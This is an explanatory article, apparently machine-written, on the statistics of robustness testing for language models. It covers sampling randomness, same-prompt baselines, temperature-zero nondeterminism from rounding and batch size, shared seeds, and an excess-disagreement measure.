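# Separating sampling randomness from the effect of a perturbation in robustness tests of text generators

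## What a robustness test of a text generator compares

A robustness test changes a machine-learning model's input in a way that should not matter and checks whether the output changes. Researchers developed the method largely on classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph and return one label from a fixed list. They now apply it to large language models, which take a written prompt and return text. A language model can give different outputs to the same prompt, so a difference between two outputs may be unrelated to the change in the input. Testers therefore need statistics to distinguish the effect of the change from random variation.

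### One image, one label

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a photograph altered so slightly that nobody could see the difference, but the image classifier GoogLeNet gave it a new label. Each pixel changed by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a classifier f as robust at an input x if f(x) = f(x′) for every input x′ within a set distance ε of x. This definition assumes that f(x) is fixed, so that the same photograph gets the same label every time. One comparison is therefore enough to test any one altered image. If the two labels differ, the classifier is not robust at x, and nobody needs to repeat the measurement. If they match, the comparison clears only that one alteration. Proving that no nearby image changes the label is much harder (for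 common network types the exact problem is NP-complete, and infeasible in practice for large networks), but the difficulty comes from the number of images to check, since each check is still conclusive.

Brau and colleagues also point out that this kind of guarantee covers stability but not correctness, since a classifier can mislabel a photograph and give the same wrong label to every image near it. Similarly, a robustness test of a text generator compares the model's outputs with each other, so a model that always gives the same false answer passes.

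### One prompt, many possible texts

A *generator* is a model that produces text and may give different outputs for the same input. A *run* is one output from the generator for one prompt under fixed settings. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to the prompt, made to test its effect on the output. Text perturbations are mostly ordinary changes such as typos, odd capitals, changed formatting and rewording. *perturber* (2026), a software service that produces perturbations on request, has a catalogue of 68 in 11 families. Text has no obvious counterpart to the pixel distance ε used for images, so testers usually rely on their own judgement about meaning to decide whether a perturbation "should not matter".

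A text generator gives each prompt an *output distribution*, which is the probability of each possible output under fixed settings. The settings include temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its choices over likely and unlikely words. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) formalize this in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. A generator S maps a prompt x to a probability distribution S(x) over texts, whereas a classifier maps an input to a label. Each run of the generator is one draw from S(x). If x′ is the perturbed prompt, the robustness question is whether S(x) and S(x′) are the same distribution, or how far apart they are.

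A text generator's output distribution is too large to write out in full. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments from which a model builds text), there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible outputs only ten tokens long, so the tester has to estimate the distribution from a handful of runs. The tester must also decide which outputs count as different. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which express the same advice in different wording. To handle such cases, they score how similar two outputs are in meaning and compare those scores. A yes-or-no question avoids this problem because its output distribution is a single number, the probability of "yes". That makes it the best case for seeing what goes wrong with the obvious test.

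### Why one run per prompt cannot answer the question

The obvious test copies the image case: run the original prompt once, run the perturbed prompt once, and see whether the answer flipped. Suppose the generator answers "yes" with probability 0.7. Two runs of the identical prompt disagree when the first gives "yes" and the second "no", or the other way round, so the probability of disagreement is

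0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

If the tester adds a comma to the prompt between the two runs and the comma has no effect, the answer will still change 42% of the time, and the tester would call this fragility.

Comparing one run of each prompt can also mislead when the perturbation has a real effect. Suppose the perturbation raises the probability of "yes" from 0.7 to 0.9, which most people would consider a large change. One run of each prompt then disagrees with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, which is lower than the 0.42 expected if the perturbation had no effect. If the original probability is 0.5, the two runs disagree half the time whatever the perturbation does. The same pattern appears in measured data. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, then asked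 again with dots in the initials. (The caption reporting these figures also rewords the end of the second question to "Was he a great man?", so the edit may have been slightly larger than two dots.) Over 168,700 runs of each question, the share of "yes" was about 0.870 for the first and 0.948 for the second. These shares imply that two runs of the first question disagree about 23% of the time, while one run of each question disagrees only about 17% of the time.

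Testing on more questions does not fix this. Over 1,000 questions like the one above, about 420 answers flip even though the comma has no effect. The larger sample estimates the flip rate quite precisely, but that rate still reflects sampling randomness rather than the effect of the comma. The tester needs the *same-prompt baseline*, which is how much outputs differ when the unchanged prompt is run repeatedly.

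Running each prompt several times and comparing the majority answers reduces sampling noise somewhat. If "yes" has probability 0.7, the majority of five runs is "yes" about 84% of the time, and two such majorities disagree about 27% of the time, compared with 42% for two single runs. But a majority vote discards information (if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.75, the majority is still likely to be "yes"), and it can remain very unstable when there are many possible answers. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compared pairs of 50-run batches from gpt-4.1-mini, taken on the same prompt under nominally identical settings. The most common answer differed between the two batches in 40% of pairs on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and in 82% of pairs on AIME, a mathematics competition with open-ended answers. Even when one GPQA batch was almost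 unanimous, the other had a different most common answer 17% of the time. Independent draws from one fixed distribution would almost never produce that result, so something besides sampling probably differed between the batches.

Sampling randomness misleads a tester most when the tester tries many perturbations and stops at the first failure. This search makes sense for images, where one counterexample is enough, but with a text generator it can succeed even when the perturbations have no effect. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will give at least one wrong answer in ten runs of the same prompt with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) controls for this. It uses an automated attack, MASTER, to find variants of mathematics questions on which a model fails, and it also runs the unchanged question as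 many times as the attack ran its variants. Repetition alone raised the failure rate, but the attack raised it further in every setting. When the researchers ran the successful variants five more times each, the failures mostly recurred.

A milder form of the problem affects summaries that report only the worst result. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of sensitivity to prompts, records the largest drop in accuracy caused by any perturbation in each group. Averaging over many questions reduces the noise in accuracy, but the largest of several noisy drops still tends to overstate the true largest drop.

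### Three different questions

When a robustness test compares distributions, whether the model is robust becomes three separate questions, and their answers can differ for the same model and perturbation.

*Did the output distribution change at all?* The tester judges this against the same-prompt baseline. In the Fisher example, the distribution plainly changed. With enough runs, a tester will often detect a change even after a trivial edit. Acharyya and colleagues consider it typical for a small change to a query to shift the distribution at least slightly, and they call such findings statistically but not "operationally" significant.

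When a claim is about something specific, such as the patient's gender in a medical question, the test should check whether outputs change more than they do under harmless rewording. This *rewording baseline* is how much outputs differ when the prompt is changed only in ways that keep its meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence in each question, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, which their test could not distinguish from chance.

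To judge whether a change is small enough to ignore, the tester must first fix an *equivalence margin*, the largest change that would count as unimportant. The two wordings of the Fisher question differ by 7.8 percentage points, which is harmless with a margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 5.

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. Suppose a model's probability of "yes" changes by 20 points under every rewording, and also by 20 points when the patient's gender is swapped. These results show no sign of a special sensitivity to gender, but a clinic still should not ignore a change of that size.

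### The statistical vocabulary

The invented data set below illustrates seven terms that recur in work on these questions. A tester runs the original prompt 100 times and gets 70 "yes" answers, then runs the perturbed prompt 100 times and gets 55.

The *effect size* is how big the change is, in units that mean something. Here it is 15 percentage points.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption being tested, usually that there is no effect. Here, it is that both prompts give "yes" with the same probability and that the gap between 70 and 55 is due to chance.

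The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. For 70 against 55, it is about 0.03 by the usual normal approximation. This means that if the perturbation did nothing, a gap of 15 points or more in either direction would appear in roughly 3 of 100 repeats of the whole experiment. It does not mean there is a 3% probability that the perturbation did nothing. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists that misreading first among 25 common ones. It also stresses that the p-value depends on every other assumption of the test. If the company that hosts the model replaced it without notice between the two batches of runs, the p-value could be tiny even though the perturbation had no effect.

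The *significance level* is the p-value cut-off that the tester fixes before seeing the data, usually 0.05. The invented result is statistically significant at that level but not at the stricter level of 0.01.

A *false positive* is a test result that indicates an effect where there is none. The significance level is the rate at which a valid test produces false positives when the null hypothesis is true. So a tester who tries 20 perturbations that all do nothing, at a level of 0.05, should expect one false positive on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 64%.

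*Power* is the probability that a test detects a change of a stated size when the change is real. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.70 and 0.55. The test detects the difference about 59% of the time with 100 runs of each prompt, but only about 16% of the time with 20. Comparing one run per prompt is also a test, but a poor one. For a prompt with "yes" at 0.7, this comparison has a false-positive rate of 42% and a power of 34% to detect a rise to 0.9.

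A *confidence interval* is a range of effect sizes that are reasonably compatible with the data. For 70 against 55, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 28 points. The 95% describes the method, which produces intervals that contain the true effect in 95% of many valid uses. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, reports that people commonly read more certainty than that into a single interval, but that they make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests.

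The interval is most useful when a test finds no significant difference. If the invented experiment had only 20 runs of each prompt, with 14 "yes" answers to the original and 11 to the perturbed version, the effect size would still be 15 points, but the p-value would be about 0.33. A careless tester would report that the model is robust to the perturbation. However, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 45 points to a rise of 15, so the data are compatible with both no change and a large fall. This is why Greenland and colleagues reject the inference from "not significant" to "small". With a large budget, it is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of inferring "large" from "significant". Wasserstein and Lazar write in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, published for the American Statistical Association, that any effect, "no matter how tiny", can produce a small p-value if the sample is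 large enough.

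## Where the randomness comes from, and why temperature zero does not remove it

Most of the randomness in a generator's output comes from the software that runs the model, which deliberately draws each token at random. Testers often try to remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, but some variation remains. Even without that variation, a single fixed output per prompt would be a poor measure of how far a perturbation has moved the output distribution.

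### From scores to text

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, and the temperature is T, token i gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. Changing the temperature is equivalent to raising each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only two tokens are in contention, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, squaring gives 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software uses *greedy decoding* instead, always taking the highest-scoring token, which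 makes the two probabilities 1 and 0.

Many systems also shorten the list of candidates before the draw. *Top-k* truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* truncation keeps the smallest group of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, top-k with k = 2 keeps the first two and rescales them to 0.67 and 0.33. Top-p with p = 0.85 keeps the first three.

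Truncation can exaggerate a small change. If two tokens have probabilities 0.89 and 0.11 and p = 0.9, the system keeps both, because the first alone falls short of 0.9. If a perturbation raises the first token to 0.91, the system drops the second, and a 2-point shift in the model's probabilities becomes an 11-point shift in the output distribution.

The software then draws one token from the remaining candidates, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. Every token therefore affects the probabilities of all later tokens. If two runs that have matched so far have a 1% chance of choosing different tokens at each step, the probability that they are still identical after 200 tokens is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Once they diverge, they may reach the same conclusion in different words, or a different choice of method early in a mathematics problem may lead to a different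 answer.

### Rounding and batch size

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested how much of this variation remains under greedy decoding and reported the results in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Two runs picked at random would therefore differ somewhere in their text at least 92% of the time.

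All 1,000 completions matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs continued the sentence about Feynman's birthplace with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, so a tester would count this first split as a change when comparing exact texts but not when comparing meanings.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of digits. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 1,230 and 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change a sum. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds many numbers for each token, and a different order of addition produces slightly different scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can reverse their ranking.

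Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order of additions varies during text generation because the batch size varies. A server processes requests from several users together, and its low-level routines, called *kernels*, divide up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. The server would give identical output for an identical set of requests, but each user controls only one request in the set, so the output they receive depends on how busy the server is. Another common explanation is that the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable sequence, but the lab argues that this is not the cause in text generation. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave exactly the same result each time.

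With kernels that keep the order of additions fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These kernels are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short sequences took 26 seconds with the default software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, adopted these kernels, so testers who run a model themselves can use them. Those who use a hosted service depend on the provider. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs at temperature 0.

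### Where rounding matters most

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how rounding affects token probabilities. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei. Each evaluation prompt was a question from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and was processed in a batch with other randomly chosen questions. They repeated each configuration 50 times and compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step, stopping where the texts diverged.

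About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8 (the abstract says 0.1 to 0.9). It grew with batch size, while the model and the type of processor made little difference.

Softmax explains this pattern. The researchers found that rounding disturbs the scores by similar amounts at all probability levels. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes the probability p of the first by roughly p(1 − p)δ. The multiplier p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.16 at p = 0.2 or 0.8, but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Rounding therefore has little effect on the probabilities when one token already has nearly all of the probability.

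Fu and colleagues measured probabilities rather than texts, but they conclude that this variation will probably have a noticeable impact on generated text at temperatures above zero too. The consequences for a robustness test may be milder. Suppose rounding sets the probability of "yes" to 0.68 or 0.72 with equal chance, independently for each run. The variation then becomes part of the output distribution, and two runs disagree 42% of the time, as they would if the probability stayed at 0.70.

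Server load biases a comparison if it differs systematically between the original and perturbed prompts. A tester who runs all the original prompts at night and all the perturbed ones at midday may be comparing server loads as well as wordings. Sending both sets of prompts in random order over the same period guards against this.

### Changes in the service, the tools and the scorer

Random order also protects against changes that the provider makes during a test. Such a change could explain why, in the earlier comparison of gpt-4.1-mini batches, nearly unanimous answers sometimes differed between batches with the same nominal settings.

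Some changes come from an intermediary. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, reports that on June 22, 2026 it began forwarding its reasoning-effort setting to Claude models from version 4.6 onwards. Before then, it ignored the setting. A test script that had always included it could therefore get different behaviour from the same request on June 21 and June 23.

Anthropic announced in a *Release notes* entry dated November 3, 2026 that text from Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark on certain platforms. Some watermarking methods bias the choice of tokens. If this one does, runs from before and after the watermark was introduced come from slightly different output distributions, and a tester should not pool them. Repeating an old test may also be impossible, because Anthropic regularly retires older models, according to its *Model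 deprecations* page.

Retrieval and tools also add variation. A model that searches the web before answering may receive different pages on Monday and Tuesday, so the text it processes changes even though the user's prompt does not. A tester can save the retrieved pages and supply the same ones to every run. This isolates the perturbation's effect on how the model uses the pages, but excludes any effect on what the model searches for. If the claim is about the whole system, the tester should leave retrieval running and treat its variation as part of the output distribution.

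The scorer can also be random. Testers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is correct. If that judge accepts a borderline answer 90% of the time, two gradings of the same text disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Greedy decoding in the tested model does not change this. Testers can store the outputs and grade some of them more than once to measure how much of the apparent variation comes from the judge.

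### Which models still accept a temperature setting

Testers may not be able to set the temperature to zero. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of language proficiency, evaluated 53 models from 13 providers and found that some do not accept temperature 0 when their reasoning mode is on. For those models, it omitted the setting and marked the "temperature 0" results with an asterisk.

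Support for sampling settings has narrowed in Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted a temperature or a top-p value, but not both in the same request. The watermark announcement of November 2026 implies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts temperature, top-p and top-k. Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports any of the three, according to OpenRouter, which ignores them if a user sends them. For Claude Fable 5.1, a temperature or top-p other than the default returns an error, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a common interface to many companies' models.

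An error is safer for a tester than a silently ignored setting, which can lead a script to record "temperature 0" next to results that the model produced at its default temperature. A tester can check for this by repeating a prompt that has a short, uncertain answer. If the only two possible answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, ten sampled runs will all agree less than 1% of the time. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the setting had no effect, because rounding alone would cause it only when the answers were nearly tied.

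### What greedy decoding measures

If a tester has batch-invariant kernels, an unchanging model and a deterministic scorer, greedy decoding gives exactly one output per prompt. Comparing one run of each prompt is then free of sampling noise, as with an image classifier. But for a yes-or-no question, the comparison shows only which answer is more probable for each prompt.

If a perturbation lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55, the greedy answer is still "yes" and the test shows no change. If it lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the greedy answer becomes "no" and the test shows a complete reversal, even though the first change is 20 times as large. At T = 1, the first change would raise the share of "no" answers from 5% to 45%, while users would hardly notice the second.

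With longer answers, the greedy output may not be the most probable one. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and after B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and its most probable continuation, for a total probability of 0.24, but the most probable answer starts with B and has a probability of 0.36. A perturbation could therefore change the greedy answer without changing the most probable one, or the reverse.

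Testing at temperature zero makes sense if the finished product uses greedy decoding, because its users will get those outputs. Temperature zero can also represent average performance fairly well. Burkert and colleagues compared one run at temperature 0 with the mean of three runs at the default temperature, using about 600 items per task for each of five models. On both grammar and translation, the average scores for four of the five models were equivalent within a margin of 5% of the scale. The exceptions were DeepSeek V4 Flash on grammar, which scored 3.4 points lower at its default temperature, and Qwen 3.6 Max on translation, which scored 4 points lower.

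However, sampling and greedy decoding can give the same average score but behave differently on individual prompts. If questions have probabilities of a correct answer spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average score is 0.5 under both methods. Yet greedy decoding rounds each question's probability to 0 or 1, which changes it by 25 percentage points on average. This matters because robustness tests depend on the individual probabilities.

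### Miller's case against lowering the temperature

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same evenly spread questions to argue that testers should not lower the temperature merely to reduce noise. Scores vary because questions differ and because the answers to each question are random. More runs per question reduce only the variance from random answers.

At T = 1, the variance between the questions' true probabilities is 1/12, and the average variance from sampling is 1/6. With one run per question, the total variance is 1/4, and additional runs bring it down towards 1/12. At T = 0, the answers are no longer random, but every question has a true score of 0 or 1, so the variance between questions is 1/4, which more runs cannot reduce. Greedy decoding therefore triples the minimum variance from 1/12 to 1/4 and leaves the variance of a single-run test unchanged. With 100 questions,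 the lowest possible standard error (the typical chance error in the average score) rises from about 2.9 to 5 points.

Lowering the temperature can also bias the average. In Miller's second example, the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. The mean score is 2/3 at T = 1, but three quarters of the questions have probabilities above 0.5, so the mean becomes 3/4 at T = 0. The minimum variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. Didenko and colleagues attribute a rise in minimum variance from 1/12 to 1/4 and the shift in the mean from 2/3 to 3/4 to a single example, but that rise in variance comes from Miller's first example, where the mean does not change.

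Both examples concern a model's average score, and the argument applies only partly to a comparison of two prompts. Suppose a perturbation lowers the probability of "yes" by 5 points on each of 100 questions, and the original probabilities are again spread evenly. Greedy decoding flips about five answers, those that started just above 0.5, and estimates the average drop with a standard error of about 2.2 points. One sampled run per prompt has a standard error of nearly 6 points. The tester needs about seven sampled runs of each prompt to match the greedy test, so greedy decoding takes less computation here.

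But this depends on the questions' probabilities being spread evenly around 0.5. If every probability starts at 0.8 or higher and the perturbation lowers each by 10 points, greedy decoding shows no change, while sampling would reveal the drop with enough runs. Since a tester seldom knows the probabilities in advance, a greedy test that finds no flips is weak evidence of robustness.

### Using the same seed for both prompts

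A starting value, the *seed*, determines the sequence of random numbers that sampling software uses. Some testers use the same seed for the original and perturbed prompts, hoping that any remaining difference in the outputs comes from the perturbation.

Using the same seed for both prompts can work well for a one-token yes-or-no answer. The software could, for example, draw a number u between 0 and 1 and output "yes" when u is below the probability of "yes". If that probability is 0.7 for both prompts, a shared u always gives the same answer to both, and the 42% false-alarm rate disappears. If the perturbation lowers the probability to 0.6, the answers differ only when u lies between 0.6 and 0.7, which happens 10% of the time. Over many seeds, the rate of disagreement equals the change in probability. With separate seeds, the rate would be 46%, mostly because of noise.

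Comparing runs that share a seed requires many seeds, because each seed supplies only one threshold, u. If u is 0.2, a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.55 does not change the output, just as it would not under greedy decoding. The tester should also analyse the runs in pairs, because runs that share a seed are dependent.

The method fails for long answers. If a harmless edit changes the chosen token at 1% of steps, then by the earlier calculation about 87% of 200-token answers will differ somewhere. After two texts diverge, using the same random numbers no longer keeps them usefully similar. But two runs of the unchanged prompt with the same seed give identical texts, at least without rounding differences, so a tester who compares these results might mistake a trivial edit for a serious disturbance. The same-prompt baseline therefore has to come from different seeds.

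A shared seed also requires software that lets the tester set one. Fu and colleagues note that even fixed seeds do not guarantee identical output, because rounding can still change the probabilities used for sampling.

### Reading the probability of a one-token answer

If the answer is a single token, a tester can avoid sampling by reading the model's probability for that token, which Miller recommends wherever possible. One request per prompt is then enough to show a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55. It is also enough to show a fall from 0.51 to 0.49, which appears as a 2-point change. In Miller's example of evenly spread questions, reading probabilities removes two thirds of the variance of a single-run test, the most that any number of repeated runs could remove.

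The tester has to add up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and "YES", since these may be separate entries in the vocabulary. Some of the probability may belong to tokens that begin neither answer, such as the first word of a refusal. If "yes" has 0.45, "no" has 0.15 and other openings have 0.40, reporting "yes" as 75% of the yes-or-no total hides the 40%, and a perturbation that mainly increases refusals might go unnoticed. Rounding still affects the measured probabilities, most of all in the middle of the range, so it is worth repeating the request a few times before interpreting a difference of one or two percentage points.

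Models that reason before answering pose a more basic difficulty, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the final token. Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning texts lead to "yes" and 30% to "no". The probability of "yes" at the final token will then be close to 1 in some runs and close to 0 in others, so one run can't reveal the 70%. The tester has to sample many reasoning texts to estimate it, which brings back the randomness that the method was supposed to avoid.

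Limited access is the other obstacle. Didenko and colleagues report that commercial hosted services rarely expose token probabilities. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, thinking is always on for these two models, and a request that supplies the beginning of the model's answer returns an error. A tester therefore cannot turn off the reasoning or supply an opening that makes the next token the answer. For models like these, repeated runs are the practical way to estimate the output distribution.

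## Measuring how much a model disagrees with itself

A tester can estimate the effect of a perturbation by running the original prompt K times and the perturbed prompt K times, then comparing the outputs in pairs. Pairs of original runs give the same-prompt baseline, and pairs of perturbed runs give the equivalent baseline for the perturbed prompt. Mixed pairs, with one run of each prompt, reflect both sampling randomness and any effect of the perturbation. With K = 10, there are 45 pairs of original runs, 45 pairs of perturbed runs and 100 mixed pairs.

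### Subtracting both baselines

Suppose every output falls into one of a few categories, such as "yes", "no" and "unsure", and the original prompt gives category i with probability pᵢ. Two independent runs both give category i with probability pᵢ², so the probability that they disagree is

1 − Σpᵢ².

The formula goes back to the statistician Corrado Gini, according to *Information as Distinctions* (2013). If the perturbed prompt gives category i with probability qᵢ, two of its runs disagree with probability 1 − Σqᵢ², and one run of each prompt disagree with probability 1 − Σpᵢqᵢ. *Excess disagreement* is the disagreement between the two prompts minus the average disagreement within each:

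(1 − Σpᵢqᵢ) − ½[(1 − Σpᵢ²) + (1 − Σqᵢ²)] = ½Σ(pᵢ² + qᵢ² − 2pᵢqᵢ) = ½Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)².

A sum of squares is zero only when every term is zero. The excess is therefore zero if the perturbation leaves the output distribution unchanged and positive if it changes any probability, however random the generator is.

In the earlier example, where the perturbation raises the probability of "yes" from 0.7 to 0.9, two original runs disagree 42% of the time and one run of each prompt 34%. Two perturbed runs disagree only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so the excess is

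0.34 − (0.42 + 0.18)/2 = 0.04.

The raw figure of 34% is below the same-prompt baseline because the perturbation makes the model more consistent. A tester who subtracted only the original prompt's baseline would get −0.08 and might conclude that the perturbation had no effect.

The table gives the same calculation for four perturbed prompts, with the original probability of "yes" fixed at 0.7.

| Probability of "yes" after the perturbation | Disagreement between the prompts | Average disagreement within each prompt | Excess |
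|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

A rise from 0.7 to 0.9 and a fall from 0.7 to 0.5 are both 20-point changes and give the same excess of 0.04, although the raw disagreement is 34% for the rise and 50% for the fall.

For a yes-or-no question, the excess is the square of the change in probability. This makes moderate changes look small, since a change of 10 percentage points gives an excess of 0.01. Taking the square root recovers the size of the change but not its direction, so with two or three categories it makes sense to report the probabilities as well.

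Population geneticists use a closely related calculation. Nei (1973), in *Analysis of Gene Diversity in Subdivided Populations*, split a population's genetic diversity into a part within its subpopulations and a part between them. The equivalent here is to mix the two groups of runs and subtract the average within-group disagreement from the disagreement in the mixture. In the 0.7-to-0.9 example this gives 0.32 − 0.30 = 0.02, half the excess, because only half of the pairs drawn from the mixture contain one run of each prompt. Anyone comparing figures from different studies should check which version each one uses.

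### Estimating the excess from a few runs

In an invented example, ten runs of the original prompt give 7 "yes" answers and ten runs of the perturbed prompt give 9. Among the 45 pairs of original runs, 7 × 3 = 21 disagree, a rate of 0.467. Among the 45 pairs of perturbed runs, 9 × 1 = 9 disagree, a rate of 0.20. Among the 100 mixed pairs, 7 × 1 + 3 × 9 = 34 disagree, a rate of 0.34. The estimated excess is the mixed rate minus the average of the other two rates, 0.34 − 0.333, or about 0.007.

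Putting the observed shares of 0.7 and 0.9 into the formula would give 0.04 instead. This shortcut in effect also compares each run with itself. Since a run always agrees with itself, the shortcut understates the disagreement within each group and overstates the excess. If both prompts have a true probability of 0.7 and each is run ten times, the shortcut gives an average excess of 0.042, about the same as the true excess for a change from 0.7 to 0.9. Leaving out the self-comparisons brings the average to zero.

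The corrected estimate can be negative. If both prompts give 7 "yes" answers out of 10, it is 0.42 − 0.467, or about −0.047. The tester should keep such values when averaging over many prompts, because replacing them with zero would bring back the bias. Averaging is usually necessary. For an unchanged prompt with a "yes" probability of 0.7 and ten runs per group, the typical chance error in the excess is about 0.06, which is larger than the effect in the worked example. Over 100 such prompts, the error in the average falls to about 0.006. (The next section covers how to test whether an observed excess is larger than chance would produce.)

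The tester should calculate the excess for each prompt before averaging. Suppose a perturbation raises the share of "yes" answers from 0.5 to 0.7 on one question and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.5 on another. Each question has an excess of 0.04, but pooling the answers would show no change because the combined share of "yes" stays at 0.6.

### Longer outputs

For longer texts, a tester can measure the distance between each pair of outputs instead of counting exact matches, then subtract the average distances within the groups from the average distance between them. *Information as Distinctions* credits the statistician C. R. Rao with extending Gini's formula this way in 1982.

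*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applies Rao's measure to responses from language models. It represents each response as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the text's meaning, and uses a distance that grows with the angle between two embeddings. With this distance, the total variation is exactly the sum of the variation within models and the variation between the models' average embeddings.

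The same algebra applies to two prompts, and the excess becomes half the squared distance between their average embeddings. The measure can therefore miss a change that leaves the average unchanged. If half of the original outputs had embeddings pointing north and half south, while the perturbed outputs' embeddings were split evenly between east and west, the excess would be zero even though no original output resembled a perturbed one. Using the ordinary straight-line distance between embeddings avoids this problem, because the excess is then zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical.

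### Running the original prompt against itself

Before attributing a difference to a perturbation, the tester should run the test twice without the perturbation and check whether the results differ. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), researchers tested whether processing texts in batches of 32 changed a small model's choice of token. They first ran each text alone twice, and none of the choices changed. They could therefore attribute the 62 changes under batching, out of 32,640 choices, to the batching.

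The control seldom shows exactly zero disagreement with ordinary serving software. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured how often changes to that software, rather than to prompts, switch an answer between right and wrong. Qwen3 4B Instruct answered 3,380 test items at temperature zero. Restarting the model with the same configuration changed the text of 24.56% of the answers and the grade of 1.38%, or about 47 items.

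Storing some of the model's intermediate results at lower precision changed 3.36% of the grades. Average accuracy barely moved because the changes nearly cancelled out (compared with one of the reference runs, 63 answers became right and 61 became wrong). A robustness test that compares only average scores would miss this kind of change.

Rane also found that the result depended on what the baseline included. Seven of the tested features would leave the output unchanged if computers did exact arithmetic. Three of them changed more grades than restarting did, by a rule Rane had fixed in advance. But so did two control runs in which the same requests arrived in a different order. When the baseline included reordering, none of the seven exceeded it. In a prompt test, the original runs should therefore differ from each other in every incidental way that they differ from the perturbed runs. For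 example, if a tester sends the perturbed prompts in a separate session, the baseline should also compare original runs from separate sessions.

A single repeat is not enough to measure the baseline. Each pair of the three restarts in Rane's study differed on between 25 and 62 items. When Rane treated one restart as a new configuration, the baseline came from the other two, which differed on only 25 items. The test then rejected a configuration that had not changed. Rane recommends at least three reference runs.

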